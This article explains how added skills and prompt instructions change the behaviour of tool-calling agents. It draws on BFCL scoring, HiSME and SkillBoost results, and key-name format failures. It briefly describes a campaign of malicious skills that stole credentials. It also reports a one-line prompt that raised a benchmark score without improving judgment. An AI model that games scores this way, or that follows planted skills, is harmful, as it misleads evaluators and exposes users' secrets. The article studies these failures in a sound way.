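# When Skills and Added Instructions Make Tool-Calling Agents Worse

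## Skills, tool calls and how calls are scored

A tool-calling agent is a program in which a large language model acts by requesting named functions, such as a web search, a file deletion or a stock order, which other software runs. Developers often give these agents *skills*, which are short reusable procedures, mostly in plain language, that explain how to do a kind of task. Well over a hundred thousand skills are now public. Skills can greatly raise an agent's success rate, but they can also do harm. In 2026 several research groups measured cases where agents with a skill or an instruction added to their prompt made needless calls, filled in wrong arguments or failed tasks they had solved without it. The measured size of these losses depends on how a benchmark counts calls.

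### From schema to result

The model's only initial information about a tool is its *schema*, a machine-readable description that gives the tool's name, its parameters, their types and which of them a call must include. The schema below adapts an item from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one of the most cited tests of tool calling. The original item appears in *BFCL* from Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests.

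```json
{
  "name": "calc_binomial_probability",
  "description": "Chance of exactly k successes in n independent trials",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "n": {"type": "integer", "description": "how many trials"},
      "k": {"type": "integer", "description": "how many successes"},
      "p": {"type": "number", "description": "chance of success per trial"}
    },
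    "required": ["n", "k", "p"]
  }
}
```

The *harness*, meaning the software around the model, places this schema in the prompt together with the user's request. In the BFCL item the user has a die that rolls a six 60% of the time and wants the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model reads both and emits a *tool call* (or function call), a structured request to run one function with stated arguments:

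```json
{"name": "calc_binomial_probability", "arguments": {"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.6}}
```

The harness parses this text, runs the function and appends the result, about 0.0013, to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation again and either makes another call or answers the user. The model only writes text, so a function runs only if the harness can parse that text as a call.

An agent re-sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so the model reads far more tokens (word fragments) than it writes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, ran Claude Haiku 5.5 through 800 multi-turn BFCL conversations and counted about 68 tokens read for each token written. An unnecessary call therefore uses far more tokens than the few it takes to write.

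### What a skill is and how it reaches the model

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, which determines whether the skill suits the current situation and goal. π is the policy, which maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action. T determines when the skill has finished, and R is an interface with a name, parameters and a return value. By contrast, a tool is a single operation that makes no decisions, a plan applies to only one task, and a prompt template is text with no rule for when to use it.

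Many skills in circulation are looser than this definition, because they leave the conditions C and T to prose. In the common format a skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, whose specification Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, summarise. At the top of the file stand a name and a *description* of at most 1,024 characters, which should state what the skill does and when to use it. Below them comes the *body*, the full instructions, which the specification recommends keeping under 500 lines. Scripts and reference documents go into subfolders. A skill for the binomial tool might look like this:

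> **Description:** Answers questions about repeated independent trials. Use when the user gives a number of trials and a chance of success.
>
> **Body:** Take n, k and p from the question and call calc_binomial_probability. For "at least k", call it for every value from k to n and add the results.

The last sentence is good advice for one kind of question. But if the user asked about *exactly* five sixes, a model that follows it makes 16 calls, 15 of them unnecessary.

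Skill text can enter the context in several ways. The simplest is for a developer to put a skill's whole body into the prompt, where it stays for every request whether or not it applies. A retriever can instead search the *skill library* (the set of skills available to the agent) at each new task or turn and paste in the closest matches. *You Live More Than Once* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a retriever and inserts the full bodies of the skills it selects. With the SKILL.md format, the agent initially sees only names and descriptions, at roughly 100 tokens per skill, and opens a body of up to about 5,000 tokens when a description seems to fit the task.

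Each arrangement has a weak point. Nothing filters text that sits permanently in the prompt, and a retriever can pick a skill that merely resembles the task. When the agent opens skills itself, its choice depends heavily on their descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues found that 52.3% of the 138,133 public files they examined gave no guidance on when to use the skill. They also ran a keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills, using queries drawn from each skill's metadata. The search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description had no detected fault and 82.6% of the time when it had one. That gap is modest and may not carry over to agents in which a language model chooses the skill.

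Researchers worried about the effects of added text before skills existed. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*) inserted irrelevant sentences into school arithmetic problems and found that models that had solved the originals often got the altered versions wrong.

Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, which placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a large marketplace to steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The experiments on extra calls and lost tasks instead concern well-meant skills, which are often untidy. Zhang and colleagues detected at least one defect in 91.8% of the public files, mainly poor descriptions, bloated bodies and badly organised resources. This figure is weak evidence of harm, though, because their detectors also flag trivial defects such as a heading that repeats the skill's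 name.

### Five kinds of faulty call

The die question is enough to show the main ways a call can fail. Suppose the agent has a second tool, calc_normal_probability, which works with the bell curve.

| Fault | What the model emits | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extra call | The correct call, then the same call with k=6 | The user did not ask about six sixes |
| Missing call | "Roughly one in a thousand", with no call | The model guessed although it had a tool for the job |
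| Wrong function | calc_normal_probability(mean=12, sd=2.19, x=5) | The bell curve only approximates this case |
| Wrong argument value | calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.167) | The model used the odds of a fair die |
| Malformed call | calc_binomial_probability(n="twenty", k=5) | n must be an integer, and p is absent |

An *extra call* is one the task did not need, even if the model wrote it correctly. A *malformed call* breaks the schema or the expected output format, so the harness rejects or misreads it. Malformed calls tend to leave a trace, such as an error message that the model can read and act on, but a wrong value can pass unnoticed. For example, with p=0.167 the function runs normally and returns about 0.129, which is a hundred times the right answer but doesn't look odd.

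Kovalenko and Redchych read the code of BFCL's multi-turn scorer and found that it silently drops any step it cannot decode, so a malformed call can be scored as a missing one. In their own runs, the small model Phi-4-mini scored zero in all four multi-turn categories because the decoder assigned to it recognised no calls in its output. A skill that disrupts the format of calls could likewise make a capable agent appear to make none.

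### Call precision and call recall

Two ratios help distinguish an agent that makes too many calls from one that makes too few. *Call precision* is the share of the agent's calls that were expected for the task. *Call recall* is the share of the expected calls that the agent made.

Take a task that expects the calls A, B and C, and an agent that makes A, B, B, C and D. Each expected call can match only one actual call, so the second B counts as surplus, as does D. Three of the five calls made find a match, and all three expected calls took place:

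- call precision = 3/5 = 0.60
- call recall = 3/3 = 1.00

An agent that made only calls A and B would have a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/3. If matching includes the arguments, a call with a wrong argument value lowers both precision and recall, because the agent has made an unexpected call and left out an expected one.

Precision depends on the list of expected calls, which may cover only one of several good ways to do the task. An agent that checks a folder before deleting a file loses precision if the list includes only the deletion, although many users would prefer that it check first. Precision also gives a repeated price query the same weight as a repeated bank transfer.

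### How BFCL scores single calls

Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the official package page, lists four versions of the benchmark. BFCL began with single calls, the third version added multi-turn tasks, and the fourth added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, score single calls by comparing structure. A program parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which keeps the function name and arguments and discards spacing and punctuation. It then compares the tree with the accepted answers. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* shows that these answers are stored in separate files from the questions.

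To pass the die question, a call must have the right function name, the right argument names and types, and accepted values. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), lists must also match in order, and an item that expects several calls passes only if all of them match. An answer also fails if it makes two calls where the item accepts one.

This method takes little computing and gives repeatable results, but it rejects some calls that would have worked. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to choose the cheapest adequate model for each request, compares BFCL's method with a more tolerant one that, among other things, lets a call omit an argument when the documented default is the right value. On 2,351 single-turn BFCL items, the tolerant method raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 84.1% to 86.7%. On 60,000 items from another dataset, it raised the same model's score from 17.4% to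 82.3%. So BFCL's method works tolerably well on the questions it was designed for, but a researcher who uses it on other data may count many working calls as failures.

The model passes some items by making no call, because none of the functions it receives fit the request. For example, a user might ask for tomorrow's weather when the only tool is the binomial one. *bfcl v3*, part of the documentation for the EvalScope testing toolkit, lists this check as relevance detection. A skill that urges the model to use its tools makes it more likely to fail these items.

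### How BFCL scores multi-turn tasks

The multi-turn part holds 800 items in four categories of 200. Each item is a scripted conversation in which the agent works with simulated services such as a file system, a trading account or a travel agency. Each comes with a *reference trajectory*, the calls that the item's author expected on every turn. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, and Kovalenko and Redchych (who used release 2026.3.23) each worked out the scoring rules, and their accounts agree on the essentials. For every turn the scorer proceeds as follows:

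1. If the reference makes a call and the model makes none, the item fails.
2. If the reference makes no call, the scorer skips the turn, whatever the model did there.
3. Otherwise the scorer runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another, and the two copies must end in the same visible state.
4. Every result that the reference calls returned must also appear among the results that the model has obtained so far, in any order.

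The item passes only if every turn does, and a conversation that runs past a fixed number of steps fails.

Harmless extra calls therefore carry no penalty, or as Kovalenko and Redchych write, "Extra calls are free". An extra call that changes something can be penalized, because a stray file or a second order usually leaves the services in the wrong state. *Critical-State RL* (2026) reports that in its own BFCL runs, extra writes, missing calls and overlong conversations lowered the score, while read-only queries did not. Even a harmful write can go unpenalized if the agent repairs the damage, for example by recreating a file it deleted.

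*RealControlBench* (2026) conflicts with the second rule. It describes a BFCL check that fails the model for calling a tool on a turn where no call is appropriate. Liu and Han found that BFCL's maintainers removed this check from the scoring eight days after introducing it, and that the function remains in the code but is never called. Their evidence is more specific, and it means the official score does not penalize a call the model should not have made on these turns.

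A trading task that *Switchcraft* reproduces from BFCL illustrates how a pass rate can miss extra calls. The user wants 150 shares at the current market price, and the reference contains two calls, get_stock_info for the price and place_order for the purchase. Suppose an agent without skills makes those same two calls. With a skill that tells it to confirm every price before trading and review every order afterwards, the agent would make four: get_stock_info twice, then place_order and get_order_details. Both runs would pass, because they reach the same final state and include all the required results. But the second run's call precision would be 0.5 instead of 1.0, and it would send the whole conversation through the model two extra times.

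Such surplus calls are common even without skills. Kovalenko and Redchych tested models on the 200 items of the basic category, whose references contain 1,142 calls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 459 reads beyond the reference but still passed 71.5% of the items. Across the open models that made any calls, steps consisting entirely of surplus calls used between 2% and 28% of the input tokens. The researchers then applied a stricter rule, under which a conversation also fails if the agent repeats a write that should happen once or makes a destructive call that the user did not request, such as one that deletes data, moves money or reaches other people. The top model on the official score, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, while Sonnet fell only to 69.0% and overtook it.

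The skipped turns can also distort scores in another way. In two of the four categories, a function or some information is missing on one turn, and the task definition requires the model to ask for it. The scripted user never answers questions, and the scorer ignores that turn. Liu and Han added one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it to act directly and not ask. On turns where information was missing, the model then attempted a call with real effects 22.8% of the time, up from 11.4%. Its official score in that category rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, but its ability to tell turns that called for action from turns that called for a question showed no detectable change. This result comes from one line tried on one model, but it matters for skills because text that makes an agent more willing to act can raise its BFCL score without making it better at judging when to act.

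Official verdicts can also be too harsh. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 200 BFCL tasks that the model MiniMax-M2.7 had attempted. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40. The causes included differences in punctuation and in parts of the state irrelevant to the request. *Forethought* (2026) lists similar cases, including valid alternative routes to the same result. Both papers report three annotators and about 89 hours of work, so they probably draw on the same review and should not count as independent confirmation. When a test compares runs with and without a skill, a scoring error that affects a task in both runs cancels out. But if the skill teaches the agent a different, valid way to write a value, the scorer may record a loss even though the result is no worse for the user.

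### Comparing runs with and without skills

To find out what a skill does, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with the skill and once without it. The run without it is the *no-skill baseline*. Each task then falls into one of four groups:

| | Passes with skills | Fails with skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes without skills** | Success in both runs | Regression |
| **Fails without skills** | Gain | Failure in both runs |

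The change in the pass rate equals gains minus regressions, divided by the number of tasks. If an agent goes from 100 to 110 successes on 200 tasks, its pass rate rises by five percentage points, but it may have gained 10 tasks and lost none, or gained 40 and lost 30. In the second case, a business that relied on one of the 30 lost tasks would not regard the skill as an improvement.

Kovalenko and Redchych added short notes to tool descriptions to mark which functions only read data and which could destroy it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy over 800 conversations barely changed, from 41.4% to 42.0%, but 76 conversations went from fail to pass and 71 from pass to fail. The researchers attributed these changes to ordinary variation in the model's output between runs. A regression in one pair of runs is therefore a reason to look closer, but some regressions will disappear when the runs are repeated.

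The choice of tasks matters as much as the pairing. Many skills come from an agent's own earlier attempts. A program reads the record of a task and extracts a procedure from it. Li and colleagues built a skill library this way from 150 tasks in BFCL's basic multi-turn category, then froze it and tested it on the category's other 50 tasks. Each test task moves the pass rate by two percentage points, and they ran every method three times to reduce noise in the results.

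Testing the library on the original 150 tasks would have made it look more useful than it is. A skill that came out of the trading task might record that the symbol for Omega Industries is OMEG and its price is 457.23. This gives the agent part of the answer on that task, but on the next one the price is out of date, and an agent that trusts it places a bad order. A test on the source task can't reveal this problem. And if a skill is kept because the agent happened to succeed when it was present, the same tasks will continue to make it look useful. Freezing the library matters for a related reason. If skills keep changing during the test, the first and last tasks are run with different libraries, and the final score doesn't measure how well either one works.

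Dividing BFCL's tasks into training and test sets can also leak solutions from one to the other. Its four multi-turn categories are variations on the same 200 scenarios, and Liu and Han found that many items in the missing-information categories have exactly the same calls as their basic versions once the altered turn is removed. Learning a library from a basic item in effect exposes it to most of the solution to the variants, so all four versions of a scenario have to go in the same set.

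## Skills learned from function-calling tasks and tested on frozen ones

In May 2026, Li and colleagues published evidence that learned skills can help a tool-calling agent, but that individual skills can also cause it to make mistakes. Their method, HiSME (Hierarchical Skill Meta-Evolving), learned a skill library from 150 BFCL tasks and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on 50 other tasks from 58% to 80%. During learning, HiSME also marked some of the skills as harmful. One triggered a workflow for an order the agent had not placed, another probably made the agent omit a required call, and several discouraged checks that the agent needed.

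### How HiSME builds and prunes a library

The library starts empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performs the tasks and, under separate prompts, also writes, judges and revises the skills. On every turn the retriever chooses skills by the user's request, the state of the conversation and recent tool errors. BFCL's checker scores the finished task, and the library then changes in five ways:

1. The model reads the record of that one task and drafts three candidate skills.
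2. After every five tasks, the model merges procedures that recur across tasks into more general skills.
3. For each skill that was in the prompt, the model judges whether it was helpful, harmful or neutral on the task.
4. The model rewrites skills whose verdicts or tests point to a fault. A new version goes live only if it passes a small set of tests attached to the skill.
5. A filter disables skills with enough harmful verdicts and too few helpful ones.

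For the merging step, a program cuts the task records into fragments and computes a weight for each pair:

w = 0.45 × shared wording + 0.35 × similarity of meaning + 0.20 × shared error text

The program links two fragments if w is at least 0.18. This threshold is low, because fragments that share no wording or errors pass it once their similarity of meaning exceeds about 0.51. But the program then keeps a group only if every fragment links to every other, the fragments come from at least two tasks, and they share something specific, such as the same tools or the same failed precondition.

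The filter counts the harmful verdicts h and the helpful verdicts p that a skill received in the latest maintenance period, and disables the skill if

h ≥ τ and p < τₚ

where τ and τₚ are thresholds. Li and colleagues describe the disabled skills as having harmful evidence and no helpful evidence, which corresponds to setting both thresholds at 1. On that reading, one harmful verdict removes a skill that has never helped, but a skill with nine harmful verdicts and one helpful one stays active until a rewrite repairs it.

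Every five tasks, full HiSME also has the model review how its earlier skills turned out and write up to five rules for each of the prompts that extract, merge and rewrite skills. Li and colleagues call these rules *meta-skills* and the version without them HiSME-static.

The verdicts are the weak point of the loop. The model estimates what each skill did from a record in which several skills may have been present, but it has no record of how the agent would have acted without a given skill. Li and colleagues acknowledge that wrong verdicts can remove useful skills and keep harmful ones. Faulty answer keys can also give the model wrong information about whether the agent succeeded, and Liu and Han confirmed 31 bad items by hand in BFCL's multi-turn part.

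### Results on the 50 held-out tasks

With the library frozen, Li and colleagues compared HiSME with three earlier methods, using three runs per method. AWM (Agent Workflow Memory) extracts workflows from successful attempts, Memento-Skills writes skills from reflections on past attempts, and SkillX builds a library with several levels of detail. Official validity is the share of tasks that pass BFCL's check, and partial credit is the average score when tasks can earn partial scores.

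| Method | Official validity | Partial credit | Tokens used in testing (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0.580 ± 0.035 | 0.778 | 3.37 |
| Memento-Skills | 0.607 ± 0.042 | 0.786 | 3.71 |
| AWM | 0.647 ± 0.012 | 0.797 | 3.62 |
| SkillX | 0.747 ± 0.046 | 0.782 | 4.21 |
| HiSME-static | 0.760 ± 0.020 | 0.820 | 3.68 |
| HiSME | 0.800 ± 0.053 | 0.827 | 3.87 |

In an average run, the agent passed 29 of the 50 tasks without skills and 40 with HiSME. This 11-task difference is far larger than the variation between runs. HiSME beat HiSME-static by only two tasks, which is within that variation, so the evidence for meta-skills is much weaker than the evidence for the library as a whole. Results with Memento-Skills were barely distinguishable from those without skills.

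Some tasks may also have regressed despite the better averages. The agent failed about 21 tasks without skills, so skills could have fixed at most that many. Since the net improvement was 11 tasks, skills could have caused up to about ten regressions. Li and colleagues don't report which tasks changed.

The held-out tasks closely resemble the training tasks. Li and colleagues ranked tasks by recurring tool combinations, mixtures of look-ups and actions, length, and typical errors in passing values from one call to the next. BFCL's basic category is also narrow. Kovalenko and Redchych count 50 conversations each for the file system, the trading account, the travel agency and the vehicle. If the split were even across these domains, the training set would include 37 or 38 of the 50 trading tasks. The result is therefore good evidence that skills carry over to new tasks with familiar tools,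 but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar tools.

It also leaves open whether the skills add unnecessary calls. Testing used 15% more tokens with HiSME than without skills, and 25% more with SkillX. Li and colleagues attribute HiSME's increase to calls that the agent would otherwise have missed, and they say call precision and recall also improved. But their tables give neither figure for the agent without skills, and the skill text uses tokens on every turn. A skill library could help the agent complete more tasks while also leading it to make more unnecessary calls.

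Another of their experiments hints at this. They started a new HiSME-static run with meta-skills from an earlier full run and compared it with a static run from scratch. The run with inherited meta-skills had higher official validity (0.771 against 0.694) but lower call precision (0.744 against 0.778). Each figure appears to come from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance.

### What each step of the loop adds

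Li and colleagues also removed one part of HiSME at a time. The fractions in this table are reconstructions from their decimals.

| Version | Official validity | Equal to | Call precision | Call recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HiSME | 0.7800 | 39/50 | 0.814 | 0.904 |
| Without the disabling filter | 0.7347 | 36/49 | 0.765 | 0.885 |
| Without rewriting | 0.6939 | 34/49 | 0.755 | 0.873 |
| Without meta-skills (HiSME-static) | 0.6939 | 34/49 | 0.778 | 0.867 |
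| Without extraction from single tasks | 0.6800 | 34/50 | 0.750 | 0.876 |
| Without merging across tasks | 0.5400 | 27/50 | 0.734 | 0.858 |

Several rows evidently leave out a task. The versions without rewriting and without extraction both passed 34 tasks, and their scores differ only because they were divided by different numbers of tasks. Because of the missing task, removing the filter could have reduced the number of passes by either two or three. Removing it also lowered call precision by about five points, which is consistent with harmful skills causing surplus calls, but a single run isn't enough to confirm this.

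HiSME-static passed 34 of 49 tasks here. In the main comparison it scored 0.760 ± 0.020, which fits runs of 37, 38 and 39 passes out of 50. If both experiments used the same settings, chance alone changed the score by several tasks, more than the measured effect of the filter.

Removing the merging step caused the largest loss. A library drawn only from single tasks scored 0.54, two tasks below the average for the agent without skills. This is again one run, but Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that a procedure that worked once may depend on details of that task, and that comparing several tasks helps separate those details from the method. In their other test, on Minecraft tasks, AWM's workflows lowered the success rate from 0.689 to 0.567.

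### The same SkillX library in two harnesses

Li and colleagues ran the same SkillX library in two harnesses. It scored 0.66 in a harness modelled on SkillX's own and 0.50 in HiSME's, a difference of eight tasks out of 50. Call precision hardly changed, from 0.703 to 0.701, but call recall fell from 0.884 to 0.836. For every 100 expected calls, the agent made roughly 126 calls in the first harness, 88 of which matched, and roughly 119 in the second, 84 of which matched. So the agent missed more expected calls in HiSME's harness but did not make more surplus ones.

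The main comparison uses SkillX's better harness, which is fair to SkillX as a rival of HiSME but makes it harder to judge whether SkillX's skills improve on no skills, because the no-skill score of 0.580 appears to come from HiSME's harness. SkillX beats that score by 16.7 points, but in the check the choice of harness alone changed the score by 16 points. In HiSME's harness, the SkillX library scored below the no-skill agent, though the check divided the tasks differently, using what Li and colleagues call a 50/50 shuffled split. Separating the effect of the skills from that of the harness would require running the no-skill agent in SkillX's harness. Surrounding software can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite a case in which a new serving adapter alone raised a model's BFCL score from 0.00 to 0.96.

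Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *SkillX*. They learned skills from 50 basic multi-turn tasks, tested on the other 150 four times per model, and inserted the text from every method into the prompt in the same way. A strong model, GLM-4.6, wrote a library with three levels: plans for whole tasks, procedures for parts of tasks, and notes on single tools. A filter rejected skills that named nonexistent tools or invalid parameters. The library raised Qwen3-32B's average pass rate from 53.7% to 63.7%, but Kimi K2's only from 65.2% to 66.8% and GLM-4.6's own from 76.7% to 79.5%. GPT-4.1 rose from 49.7% to 60.0% with GLM-4.6's skills, but only to 50.7% with its own.

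These gains may be slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues say they stopped refining the library when the test score no longer improved. GLM-4.6's reported 79.5% on BFCL matches the score of the best of the six library versions they tested. The other five scored between 78.5% and 78.8%, so picking the best version added at most one percentage point.

Their analysis of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps with hundreds of functions, points to a different kind of harm. Qwen3-32B did best with the plans alone, and adding the detailed procedures and tool notes could lower its score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the retrieved skills too closely instead of adapting them to the new task.

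### Skills that HiSME judged harmful

The clearest case in HiSME's records is the skill trading_order_confirmation_workflow. It came from trading tasks such as multi_turn_base_118, where the user looks at a watchlist, removes the first stock, buys 100 shares of Apple at the market price, asks about the latest order and then cancels it. The order's number appears only in the result of the purchase, so the agent has to reuse it in later turns. Under the skill's first version, if the user asked about the order in the next turn without giving its number, the agent was to call get_order_details with the number place_order had just returned.

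Then the retriever offered the skill in multi_turn_base_143, where the user asked about a past order. The agent had placed no order in that session, but the skill pushed it toward the confirmation workflow anyway. This is an example of prompt pollution, in which advice that is correct for one situation misleads the agent in a similar one. The skill already had a helpful verdict from task 118, so with both thresholds at 1 the filter would have kept it. HiSME rewrote the trigger instead. The new version applies only if the agent called place_order on the previous turn of the same session, and it explicitly excludes cases where the user only mentions a past order.

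A strict reader would have reached the same conclusion from the first version, which already began with an order being placed. The rewrite mainly adds an explicit exclusion.

The skill vehicle_brake_before_engine_start had the agent call pressBrakePedal before starting the engine, but didn't specify how far to press the pedal. In a maintenance test, the model pressed it only halfway (pedalPosition=0.5), while the vehicle's interface requires a full press. The repaired skill specifies exactly 1.0 and exempts the case where the brake is already fully pressed, which also avoids a repeated call. It is less clear that the skill did harm here, because without it the model might have left out the brake altogether, and the engine would not have started either way.

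Another skill, a stylistic one, advised the agent to keep messages to customer support brief. It received a harmful verdict on a task where a vague request called for contacting support, because the model judged that the advice had probably blocked the call. In BFCL, a single missing call can fail the whole conversation. A skill about invoices received a helpful verdict because it led the agent to leave out an insurance number that the call did not need. HiSME derived a rule for its extraction prompt from these two cases: record how a function's parameters work once several tasks confirm the pattern, and ignore stylistic preferences unless they prevent errors.

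Words such as "urgent" or "problem" in the user's message triggered some travel skills, which HiSME linked to harmful or unsupported behaviour. These words describe the user's mood more than the state of the booking, and an urgent request may need the same calls as a calm one. HiSME's new rule required a skill's trigger to depend on something the agent can verify, such as a function's precondition or a value from an earlier turn.

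Finally, several vehicle and travel skills encouraged the agent to skip checks. Skipping a check saved a call when the agent already knew the relevant state, but led to wrong arguments when the agent needed the check to work out its next call. To fill a car's tank, for example, an agent has to know how much fuel is already in it. Skipping the check could also increase the number of calls, presumably because a wrong guess led to an error or a correction. HiSME responded with a rule against skills that omit verification unless several successful tasks show that omitting it is safe.

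All of these diagnoses come from the language model that assigned the verdicts, and the evidence for the extraction rules comes from a run whose label suggests a 50/50 split. The diagnoses are best read as plausible accounts of how a skill can cause harm, and they don't show how often it does.

### When skipping a look-up saves a call and when it spoils one

In *SkillBoost*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught their agents nearly the opposite lesson from the same benchmark. They repeatedly edited a single skill document, keeping an edit only if it repaired more training tasks than it broke. The final document for BFCL included the instruction to "execute directly without exploration, and never repeat calls or use exploration/auth functions". Exploration here means calls such as listing a folder or fetching an order history, and "auth" functions log the agent into a service.

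The learned skills did well on held-out tasks. The table compares their BFCL accuracy, in percent, with that of skills written by human experts, skills generated by a language model in one attempt, and skills learned by two other methods, Trace2Skill and SkillOpt.

| Model | No skill | Human | Language model | Trace2Skill | SkillOpt | SkillBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.7 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.3 | 45.7 | 54.0 |
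| Qwen 3.7 Max | 49.3 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 38.0 | 32.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50.7 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.3 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 28.4 | 34.6 | 44.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27.0 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 29.3 | 34.7 |

SkillBoost helped all five models, and the agents made 14.9% fewer function calls with skills. But 12 of the 20 results for the other kinds of skill were below the no-skill score. Trace2Skill more than halved Qwen 3.6 Plus's accuracy. Lin and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting, and Qwen's accuracy with that skill was 17.7 points lower on test tasks than on training tasks. But this implies an accuracy of only about 41.7% on the training tasks, so overfitting is probably not the whole explanation.

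The smaller differences deserve little weight because the paper gives different SkillBoost scores elsewhere, 48.5% instead of 54.0% with Opus and 20.8% instead of 34.7% with Kimi, without explaining why. The gains also can't be attributed to skipping look-ups alone, because the last version of the skill also prescribes an output format for calls.

Whether a look-up is wasteful depends on what the agent already knows. If place_order has just returned an order number, fetching the order history to find that number adds nothing. In task 118, the user wants to remove the first stock on a watchlist, and the agent can learn that this is Nvidia only by calling get_watchlist. The second version of SkillBoost's document listed get_watchlist among the functions never to call for preparation or checking. The third version allowed such calls if the user explicitly asked for them, which covers task 118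 but not a user who says "sell whatever is first on my list".

BFCL's scoring treats these two errors very differently, because it ignores extra look-ups but requires the results of the look-ups in the reference. Kovalenko and Redchych found that 532 of the basic category's 1,142 reference calls only read data. An agent that skips one of these calls can fail even if it guesses the right value. A ban on exploration can therefore raise the official score only indirectly, for instance by keeping the agent within its step limit. Lin and colleagues allowed ten rounds of reasoning and action, so an agent that used several rounds to list folders might have run out before it finished. They also report 23.1% fewer cases with more than 20 calls.

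The login rules have the same problem. The document's second version required the agent to call message_login before sending a message, and the fourth forbade automatic logins. Neither rule suits every task, because the right choice depends on whether the service starts out logged in. One of HiSME's held-out tasks, multi_turn_base_51, requires a login before the message, so an agent that strictly followed the fourth version would omit that call.

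The third version also listed functions that the agent must call whenever their service is involved, including send_message and post_tweet. This instruction could cause harmful extra calls. An agent that followed it literally would send a message even when the user only wanted to read their messages. The fourth version omits the list.

An agent that lacks a value can look it up, ask the user or guess. SkillBoost's first three versions included an instruction to explain what was missing. The fourth dropped that instruction but kept most of the ban on look-ups, which leaves guessing as the easiest option. Selecting edits by BFCL score is unlikely to restore the instruction. When Liu and Han told the model Gemma 4 31B to ask before guessing, it improved by 4.5 points at judging when to act and when to hold back, but its official score fell in three of the four multi-turn categories.

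## Skill text that changes the format of a call

When a user asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, Qwen3-14B without a skill writes a call that passes BFCL's check. With a skill in its prompt, it chooses the same function and the same numbers but changes one key:

```text
{"name": "math.gcd", "arguments": {"num1": a, "num2": b}}
{"function_name": "math.gcd", "arguments": {"num1": a, "num2": b}}
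```

Here a and b stand for the user's numbers. The scorer looks for the function under "name", so the second call fails. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (Chen, Chen and Kong, 2026) examines how much of a skill's measured effect comes from the model's choice of functions and arguments, and how much comes from the format of the call. Scores for learned skills, such as SkillBoost's, usually combine both effects.

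A skill's layout seems to matter much less than its effect on the format of the call. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) rewrote one spreadsheet skill as numbered steps, bullet points, a checklist and plain prose, and found no detectable difference for any model.

### Scoring the same calls without the key name

Chen and colleagues collected high-scoring runs by three Qwen3 models and had GPT-4o turn each collection into a skill. They then tested eight Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, on 300 single-turn BFCL items with each skill added to the prompt. They also tested a "Contract" prompt, which describes the expected JSON with its "name" and "arguments" keys.

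To isolate the effect of the keys, they scored every output twice. *Canonicalized scoring* first renames equivalent keys to one standard form and then applies the usual check:

canonicalized accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[AST(φ(ŷᵢ), yᵢ) = 1]

Here ŷᵢ is the model's call on item i, yᵢ is the accepted answer, φ is the renaming step, and AST is the structural comparison, which returns 1 for a match. The renaming step treats "name", "function" and "function_name" as the same key, and "arguments", "parameters" and "params" as another. It doesn't fix a wrong function, a missing argument, a missing function name, or a different call structure.

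Any change in the standard score then splits into two parts:

Δ standard = (Δ standard − Δ canonicalized) + Δ canonicalized

The bracketed part is due to key names, and the last term is everything else. With the skill from the 235B model's runs, the 14B model's standard accuracy fell from 64.3% to 52.7%. Calls that were right except for the key account for most of that fall. The pass counts below are reconstructed from the percentages.

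| Qwen3-14B, 300 items | No skill | With skill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under standard scoring | 193 | 158 | −35 |
| Fail only because of the key | 40 | 72 | +32 |
| Pass under canonicalized scoring | 233 | 230 | −3 |

Key names accounted for 10.7 of the 11.7 points lost. The skill caused 48 regressions under standard scoring, and 35 of them became correct after the keys were renamed.

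The 35 failures still matter, because a harness that looks for the function in the "name" field won't find it and can't run the call, even if the arguments are correct. The standard score predicts how the agent would do with such a harness, while the canonicalized score assumes a harness that accepts any of the equivalent keys. A developer whose harness rejects these calls can add a few lines of code to rename the key, which is much easier than finding out why a model chooses the wrong function.

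Mismatches of this kind also occur in real serving software. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026), a BFCL score depended almost entirely on the serving adapter. With the original adapter, the server recognised none of the calls that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote. A separate program searched 100 of the rejected outputs and recovered 97 well-formed calls, 92 of which passed BFCL's checker. The server had reported no errors, so its log looked the same as if the model had made no calls. The same mistake can occur in the final checks of agent tests. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project on infrastructure for agent tests, lists among its failure types a verifier that rejects recognisable values because the agent spelled a key in a different style.

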